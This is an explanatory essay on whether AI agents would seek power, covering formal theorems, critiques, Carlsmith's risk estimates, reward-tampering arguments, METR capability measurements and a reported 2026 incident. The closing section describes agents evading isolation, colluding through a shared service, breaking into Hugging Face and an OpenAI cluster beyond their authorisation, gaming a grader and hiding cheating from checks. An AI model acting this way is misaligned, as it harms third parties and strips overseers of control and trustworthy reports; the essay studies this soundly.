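The proof rests on symmetry. Take any goal for which being off is best, and swap its reward with the reward of one of the other end states:

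| Goal | Off | A | B | C | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Off |
| Swap off and A | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Swap off and B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 | B |
| Swap off and C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 9 | C |

Every goal that favours shutdown has three such partners that favour staying on, and no two shutdown goals share a partner. These four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on. The count is the same whatever the numbers are. It becomes a probability only if all the arrangements are equally likely. Drawing every reward independently from the same distribution guarantees this.

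In larger environments, Turner and colleagues look for cases where the long-run options left open by one action contain a copy of those left open by another, meaning that the options match once some states are relabelled. They prove that at least as many rearrangements of a goal favour the action with the larger set of options as favour the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is left with a single "game over" screen, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of different long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them don't resemble the game's normal score.

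The researchers also describe a small environment in which one action leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67) but is the best choice for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the others. So it isn't true by definition that most goals favor gaining power. They caution that their results cover only agents that plan perfectly in finite environments they can observe completely. They prove that these agents tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments, but only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

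### From perfect planners to trained agents

Alexander Turner, who led that work, later criticized it. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the result, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the post portrays reward unrealistically, since a trained network's goal need not be its training reward.

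Follow-up work had already relaxed the assumption of perfect planning. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. It calls the procedure retargetable if changing the setting can switch its choice from one group of outcomes to another. For example, a crude Pac-Man program might take a number from 1 to 6, run into the ghost if the number is 1 and escape otherwise. It doesn't maximise anything, yet five of its six settings keep the player alive. In general, if each setting that leads to shutdown can be matched with n settings that avoid it, with none shared, then at least n/(n + 1) of all settings avoid shutdown. In the Pac-Man example, n is 5.

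An agent's tendency to seek power may depend on how capable it is. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with traps and treasure, DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room. No change of reward could have made it leave, so it wasn't retargetable in that respect. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores much better, and changing its reward can send it to quite different parts of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because part of what makes a method good is that people can use it for many tasks. If so, today's agents could look safe only because they can't yet carry out the plans in which power would help.

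In the same game, whether most goals favour survival depends on whether they concern outcomes or actions. Suppose the player will die unless she climbs down a ladder on her first move. If rewards are assigned at random to outcomes, most goals favour the ladder, since a living player can reach many more outcomes. If they are assigned at random to the five possible first moves, four goals in five favour a move that kills her. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results are less worrying for agents whose goals concern actions, though they expect such agents to be less useful. A language model trained to follow rules of conduct may partly be an agent of this kind.

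Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether training would remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. They consider all the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. For the agent that trained on levels with the coin always at the end, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end. Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on through states it never met in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of those states. You can rearrange them freely and still have a goal that fits the agent's training, so the symmetry argument applies again.

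In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can move to one of these states and stay there, staying is worth ten times a single visit. Shutdown can then be best only if its reward is more than ten times that state's reward, and swapping the two rewards makes shutdown the worse choice. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown, which is 90 percent when n is nine.

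Part of this result comes from how the model is set up. In the earlier result, an agent that was shut down received the shutdown reward at every step forever, but here it receives that reward only once, and no reward can be negative. The model therefore excludes agents that would prefer shutdown because every future open to them has negative reward. The result also applies only when the agent is in a new situation and cannot return to any state from its training. If developers include many kinds of shutdown in training, fewer situations will be new in this way. Most importantly, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. They list these assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to be true.

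### Why useful does not mean pursued

Thorstad's objection is that the case for catastrophe needs far more than the claim that power is useful. Thorstad separates four claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.
- The agents that people actually train will be misaligned enough to do this.

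Even the claim that power helps an agent achieve its goals needs some care. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis depends on what it means to promote a goal, which could be, for example, to make its achievement more probable. The larger problem is that an agent may not pursue something that would help it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow says a billionaire's wealth would be useful to him, but he doesn't pursue it because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

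One reply is that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That is true of breaking the law or hurting people, which matter only to an agent that cares about them. It is less convincing for delay and the risk of failure, which make most plans worse whatever the goal is and tend to shrink as an agent becomes more able.

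Thorstad argues that an agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree only if it had one of two severe defects. It would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. The theorems show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, but not that agents will have either defect. That result helps explain why people might fail to stop a dangerous agent, but not why the agent was dangerous in the first place. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has more power if it is better placed to achieve its goals, which could be good ones such as saving the whales.

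This objection still stands, and having more power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each friend has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would gain by disempowering others.

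### Whether counting goals gives a probability

Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, if Dreamland is large enough, most goals favour going there. In the toy case, splitting "off" into nine dream states would reverse the result, because nine of the twelve end states would then be in Dreamland.

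If the theorem predicted behaviour, Dreamland would be an easy way to solve the problem of shutdown. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, then we can't conclude much from counting states. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which seems right. The fraction three in four rests on the assumptions that there are four end states and that an agent's attitude to each is no guide to its attitude to the others.

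He also objects that training doesn't shuffle values at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers could be swapped, but it wasn't by luck that he ended up with the values he has. He also doesn't become more likely to commit a crime as the number of possible crimes grows, even though more rearrangements of his values would favour committing one.

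Counting arguments of this kind give the wrong answer about neural networks. Among the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more get new cases wrong than right, so counting functions would predict that networks almost never generalise. In fact they routinely generalise, because training heavily favours some functions over others. The same is presumably true of goals, so Krakovna and Kramar's fraction can't serve as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown, though that probability may still be high.

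Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. He assumes that no possible world is better than any other on average, that high and low values are equally likely, and that an agent's desire for one world reveals nothing about its desire for another. A world here is a complete description of what happens, including what the agent does. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as seizing resources or leaving them alone.

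He does find that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. The tendency to avoid chance arises because a gamble's expected value is an average over possible results, and averages vary less than single values. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. That square root is 1 for an option with a certain result and 0.5 for one with four equally likely results. The certain option is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst.

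None of these tendencies is the same as seeking survival or resources. Gallow notes that if an agent is very disruptive, protecting its life might leave more to chance than ending it. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result is consistent with the toy case, though the two may seem to conflict. A random goal is equally likely to rank A above or below being off, and the same is true of B and C. Staying on is still the better choice for three in four random goals, because it is the first step towards A, B and C. This is an example of the tendency Gallow describes towards options that give more choices later. He disputes whether keeping choices open should be called seeking power.

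How much plans for different goals converge depends on how goals are distributed. In a discussion of an early draft, Gallow said that his way of spreading probability over desires was the place to object, and he asked critics what they would use instead. A natural objection is to his assumption that the values an agent gives to different worlds are independent. An agent that wants few power cuts will give similar values to many worlds that differ only in other ways, and control over the grid will help it in nearly all of them. Independent draws may therefore understate the convergence for goals about some feature of the outside world.

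His results also aren't reassuring if goals really are random. He proves that in a single choice among n options, each option has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. If one of four options were a catastrophe, an agent with random goals would have at least a one in eight chance of choosing it. The reassuring part of the critics' case is their claim that trained agents won't have random goals.

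### When an agent would seek power by default

Tarsney looked for conditions under which the answer is yes. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles such as a 30 percent chance of one outcome and a 70 percent chance of another. He assumes that the agent maximises expected value, and that its goal is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no goal, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. He doesn't assume that its desires for different outcomes are independent.

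An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose an option that allows everything another does and something more. If the larger range of possibilities extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and may accept some risk to get it. If an option's range contains only a relabelled copy of the other's range, the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other, and more likely if its range extends the copy in every direction.

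Comparing the ranges of outcomes open to an agent gives a better argument for survival than counting those outcomes does. An agent that stays on can do nothing, which, with some idealisation, has the same result as being off. Staying on therefore lets it reach every outcome that being off would, along with many others. This holds even if an agent that is off can dream, because an agent that stays on can reach those dream states too. Free information likewise adds options without removing any, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The same is roughly true of all-purpose resources such as money and computing power.

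However, real choices nearly always involve giving something up, and then the ranges of what each option makes possible only partly overlap. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of situations by power can settle every such case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine should take the first option, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 92 percent likely. If the agent wants only one outcome, the second option is better because it gives a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goal, although the thesis was supposed to apply without our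 knowing that goal.

### What training for long tasks adds

Defenders of instrumental convergence can keep much of the thesis without assuming that goals are random. They need only claim that most of the goals designers would produce by mistake give an agent reason to seek power. This is plausible for avoiding shutdown, since an agent with almost any long-term goal of its own has some reason to keep pursuing it. It is less plausible for taking control from people, because many mistakes produce goals close to the intended one, and these may keep most of the concern for people that the designers wanted.

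An argument from training is a stronger reply because it involves no counting. On a long and difficult task, an agent that stops halfway, loses its access or runs out of memory usually fails. Training that rewards success will therefore strengthen whatever keeps the agent running and supplied, even if nobody intended it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, argues that a system with misaligned goals of wide scope would behave well in training as long as it expected to be penalized for behaving badly. The high rewards it earned would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. After training, it could seek power more directly. This explains how such goals might last, but it assumes that the system already has them and understands its situation well enough to wait.

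One objection is that people seek power because evolution made them that way, and AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument that AI systems might seek power rests on power's usefulness, not on any resemblance to humans. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that don't seek power, and developers who are trying might not find it very hard.

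Training on long tasks makes agents more likely to pursue useful subgoals, but not more likely to pursue them without limit. An agent that has learned to save its work, ask for more memory and retry a failed login has learned to seek resources on the scale of its tasks. Whether it would take over a data centre if it could depends on how those habits extend to situations unlike its training, and neither the theorems nor the objections to them can show that. Developers can also discourage resource-seeking by rewarding agents for stopping when told to and for staying within their permissions.

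An agent's reason to seek power also depends on how much it could gain. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value could do no better in any other position, whatever its goal, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a good chance of reaching such a position would therefore have a strong reason to try, unless it already expected to get nearly everything it wanted or would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world where many people, companies and AI systems hold one another in check, seeking power would usually be risky and would bring much less of it. We could then predict little about a particular agent's behaviour from the fact that power is generally useful.

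## What else must hold before the result is a catastrophe

When an AI system does something its developers don't want, they usually notice and stop it. Suppose the agent that maintains an electricity company's code loosens a safety limit because this reduces power cuts. An engineer spots the change or an alarm goes off, the company restores the old setting, and the developers adjust the reward so that the agent doesn't do it again. Carlsmith calls this correction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers it easy when a laboratory catches its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and can shut it down, but much harder when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

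### When correction fails

Correction works in the easy case because people see the problem early and can still undo the damage, and because the agent doesn't work against them. Whether these conditions hold depends on how far ahead the agent plans, what it can reach, what kind of harm it does, and how capable it is compared with the people and systems that check it.

An agent that plans only a few minutes ahead has nothing to gain by waiting, so a flaw in its goal tends to show while people are still watching closely. An agent with long-term goals may do better by behaving well for years after its release, until it is unlikely to get caught. Carlsmith adds that such an agent could lose its reasons for behaving well without doing anything itself, for example if other AI systems caused so much disruption that people could no longer respond.

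The agent also needs some way to affect the world on a large scale. If it can edit only a test copy of the billing program, it can damage only that copy, however bad its goal is. Carlsmith considers resources a system might use, including stolen money, rented computers, automated factories, and workers it could pay, persuade or blackmail. Most of these have limits. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, research needs laboratories and time, and large building projects are hard to hide. Hacking skill helps only if it can beat the defences in place at the time.

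Some harms can't be reversed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, warn that in the most severe cases people may be unable to detect an incident, trace it to an AI system or recover from it. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has been released. Irreversible harm doesn't require a long horizon or concealment. In Russell's story, the cancer machine finishes its trial within weeks and doesn't need to deceive anyone.

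An agent that plans better than its overseers can predict which behaviour they will catch. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as lying to people or breaking out of a test environment, which developers can then try to train away. But if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. He therefore sees reasons to expect fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer. A fall in observed bad behaviour could mean that systems are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection. The danger depends on how much more capable the agent is than its overseers, who will have AI systems of their own.

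### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned these considerations into a six-premise argument about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and reviewers later did the same. The table compares his figures with those of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave their final figures in May 2023.

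| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% |
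| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% | 65% |

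In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith multiplies the figures, so halving any one of them halves the result. Setting the sixth premise to 100 percent would raise his result only from 5.1 to 5.4 percent, while doing the same for the third or the fifth would raise it to 12.8 percent. Someone who thinks that companies already have the means and the motive to build such systems can set the first two to 100 percent and get about 10 percent. Carlsmith got results from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high figures for all the premises.

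On the first four premises alone, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is 13.5 percent using Carlsmith's figures and 10.4 percent using the superforecasters'. Carlsmith and the superforecasters therefore nearly agree about the chance of serious harm but disagree about what would follow it. The superforecasters thought people would almost always contain a failure of that size, while Kokotajlo thought people almost never would.

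Other reviewers also disagreed about correction. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the fifth premise at 20 percent. He thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI progress suddenly accelerated, because many actors would be competing and people could use cybersecurity, control over computing power, and AI tools. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the overall risk above 77 percent. He expected governments and companies to respond badly to warnings, and he thought few systems would be capable enough to do great harm yet weak enough for people to stop. Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002 percent. He differed from Carlsmith most on the third premise, which he put at 0.1 percent.

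Soares and Kokotajlo also worried that multiplying the probabilities of many premises produces figures that are too low. When forecasters estimate a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, many safeguards must have failed, which makes the next failure more likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate estimates does give a lower figure, one fifth of their overall estimate. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but he doubts that this removes much of the bias.

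### An agent that secures its own reward

The fourth premise requires an agent to have a reason to act against people. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent learning from reward could have such a reason even if its designers rewarded exactly the right things.

Suppose the electricity company sends its agent a high number on each day without a power cut. The agent has to work out whether it is rewarded for keeping the lights on or for receiving the number. Both explanations fit all the data, because the number has always arrived when the lights stayed on. The agent could separate them by sending itself a high number during a power cut. Since that number is its only evidence about reward, a successful test would support the second explanation, and no observation could refute that explanation.

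Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to run. Suppose it earns 0.6 a day by doing its job and would earn 1 a day by controlling the signal. It gives the second explanation a 1 percent chance, and if that explanation is wrong, it earns nothing on the day it spends on the test. The test then has a one-time expected loss of 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, for each day the agent runs. The test is worthwhile if the agent expects to run for more than about 150 days.

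An agent that settled on the second explanation would want to control the signal and then protect it from people, who might take it back. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already described the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world and neutralises every intelligent threat to give itself the maximum reward. Such an agent would always gain a little from more protection. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving them none for growing food.

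The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its reward, including the one about the signal.
- It has no strong built-in bias against that explanation.
- It understands the value of learning and plans accordingly.
- Testing the two explanations costs it little.
- Its possible actions are varied enough that some way of taking over the signal exists.
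- It is likely to beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The second is the most doubtful. Training makes networks far more likely to learn some goals than others, and nobody knows which of these two it makes more likely. A person can understand that a drug would make them feel their children were safe and still not take it, because they care about the children. The argument also applies only to an agent that is still trying to earn reward. Developers usually reward language models only during training, so a deployed model may have no reward signal to take over.

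The assumption that the agent loses little by running the test depends on oversight. In the example, if the agent has more than about a 0.7 percent chance of being caught and permanently switched off, the test isn't worthwhile, no matter how much time the agent has left. A more capable agent might find a test that nobody would notice, so this protection weakens as the agent improves.

To support the last assumption, Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares people's chances against such an agent to their chances against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. But people can decide in advance what an agent has access to, and they could have unplugged AlphaGo at any time. Designers can also change the agent's incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes designs in which an agent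 gains nothing by tampering with its reward.

### Why passing a test may prove little

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) extends the argument to long-term planning agents in general. It defines these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. The paper, whose co-authors include Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal this.

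CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that it is difficult to test whether an agent would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so. A test that offers a real chance is as dangerous as releasing the agent, but if the test doesn't offer one, a capable agent may realise that an attempt would fail and behave well. Uuk and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers may have no responsible way to run realistic experiments on the most dangerous behaviour.

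This is a strong objection to relying only on how an agent behaves in tests. It is weaker against tests that the agent mistakes for real use, and it doesn't apply to agents too weak to tell tests from real use. Researchers may also learn something by examining the network itself, which doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. Deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable" is the hard part, since the researchers don't trust testing to identify the dangerous ones. Controls on resources avoid this problem only if computing power predicts danger well. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues for judging agents by how autonomously they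 operate instead.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

The best-known measurements of this kind of capability come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. In METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty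 and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can still be unreliable. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's standard tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs require background knowledge and dealing with other people. The November update added more open-ended work, and Newsroom America reports that METR's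 staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems may also perform much worse on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80 percent success and found that estimates for METR's tasks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on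 its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

These measurements are good evidence that AI systems can now carry out long technical tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system could defeat people trying to stop it, because most of METR's tasks have no opponent. A model that completes a long programming task half the time may be unable to hide stolen computing power from security staff for a month. But a 50 percent success rate is reassuring only if failing has serious consequences for the agent, because an agent whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying.

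### The case for gradual correction

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every number in the network, run it in any situation as often as they like, and retrain it when it misbehaves. Belrose and Pope also argue that training should remove secret plotting, because the parts of the network used for plotting could be used for the task instead.

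Researchers can repeat experiments, which is a good reason to give Carlsmith's third premise a lower probability than he did. But they can read the numbers in a network without understanding what those numbers do, and, as Ngo and colleagues argue, training may reinforce a plot because it leads the agent to behave well. Correcting mistakes also takes time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. If so, people have about half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

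Institutions may act on warnings or ignore them. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. But countries have held back from human cloning, and some cut back on nuclear power after accidents. The response to AI failures could be more like the response to nuclear accidents if the harm is sudden and its cause is obvious, and more like the response to climate change if the harm is gradual or the activity causing it is profitable.

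People who expect gradual correction to work also expect other AI systems, companies and governments to resist a system that seeks power. Such resistance would make a takeover by a single agent less likely, especially if those resisting have equally capable AI. It would help less if many agents are copies of a few models and share the same flaw. Competition can also weaken resistance, because a company that spends more on safety may fall behind one that spends less. Humanity could also lose power without any one system taking over. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have little power over their future although no single person or institution rules the world.

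The remaining argument is that people decide what an AI system can access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that one that took instructions too literally would fail early. This is a good answer to Russell's cancer machine, since a hospital would not give a new system control over everyone's medical treatment. It is less convincing for an agent that behaves well under supervision and acts differently once it has more power. People also have reasons to grant access too soon, because an agent that can spend money and change live systems is more useful than one that has to ask first. Even so, a company can restrict an agent's access without knowing its goal, so this condition is easier to prevent than the others.

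## What AI agents have done in tests and in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI tried to keep a large group of AI agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions. Within days, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. This is the fullest real example of AI agents doing harm in pursuit of a goal their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside one. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

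### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. No OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of these tasks. Some of them are probably impossible, since the test's creators estimate that for 30 to 40 percent of the programs the specified flaw offers no way in. (A model can still pass an impossible task by cheating, which may be why the unsolved share is only 22 percent.)

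OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 7 and 8 July. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use. OpenAI ran the models without several of the safeguards in its public products to find out the most they could do.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents in a shared service for installing software, and it left them a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages on the service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

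OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit the specified flaws, and it told the agents that no other method would count. The agents acted as if their goal was to get a passing grade. On a solvable task, that goal and the intended one lead to much the same behaviour. An impossible task reveals the difference, because an agent with the intended goal reports that it has failed, while one trying to pass has to cheat.

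The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some had reached the internet and read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next days looking for a way around this check. To learn how the grader worked, they tried to get better internet access, login credentials and records of earlier attempts at the test. One agent with a large allowance of computation sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

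On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and shared them with the group. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to attack Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about the grader. Over 90 percent of the agents then active on the message board took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster there. The company says its customers' data was not affected.

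None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they already had. People who argue that an agent could cause catastrophe usually imagine one whose plan works. These agents were skilled enough to gain access to other people's systems, but their plan was harmful and pointless because they were wrong about the grader and weren't skilled enough to discover their mistake.

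### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and the investigators used an AI model to sort the reasons that appeared there. Most agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
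| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to restart the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents looked for information, access and credentials, even though they had many different programs to attack. These are the kind of subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But this is a limited test of instrumental convergence, because the agents had such similar final goals. They were all trying to pass the same test and expected to face the same grader.

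The prediction about survival was much less accurate. Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that the others could learn something about the grader. One of them had most of its allowance left and hesitated, but other agents urged it on. It decided that its own chance of passing was already close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." This partly fits the theory, in which survival is valuable only as a means to the goal. But an agent that cared only about its own grade would have gained nothing from helping the others. Either these agents had learned a broader goal than passing their own task, or they had a habit of cooperating that didn't depend on any goal.

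The agents also knew that the attack was not part of their task. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the sample of transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was intended. The agents also looked for ways to hide their cheating, mostly from automatic checks and rarely from people.

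Ethical objections seldom changed what an agent did. In one case where they did, an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another agent said no because this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were using a hacked system at the time. OpenAI quotes a few agents that left the group, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

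Most of the agents continued the attack even though they could state what OpenAI had authorised and that the attack went beyond it. This weakens the most natural reply to the theorem about how much information a safe goal needs, which is that language models already have information about what people want.

### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI says the agents' online search for solutions was a main cause of the incident and treats it as reward hacking, which it illustrates with its old boat-racing agent. Wijk and colleagues emphasize the grader more. They estimate that about 60 percent of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the grader or see its code, while about 30 percent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

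An agent looking for solutions has a reason to stop once it finds one. These agents already had the correct flags but kept going because they thought they still had to convince the grader. That is closer to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's prediction that a capable agent will turn its attention from the task to whatever decides its reward. The resemblance is loose, since these agents were trying to pass a test, not take permanent control of a reward signal.

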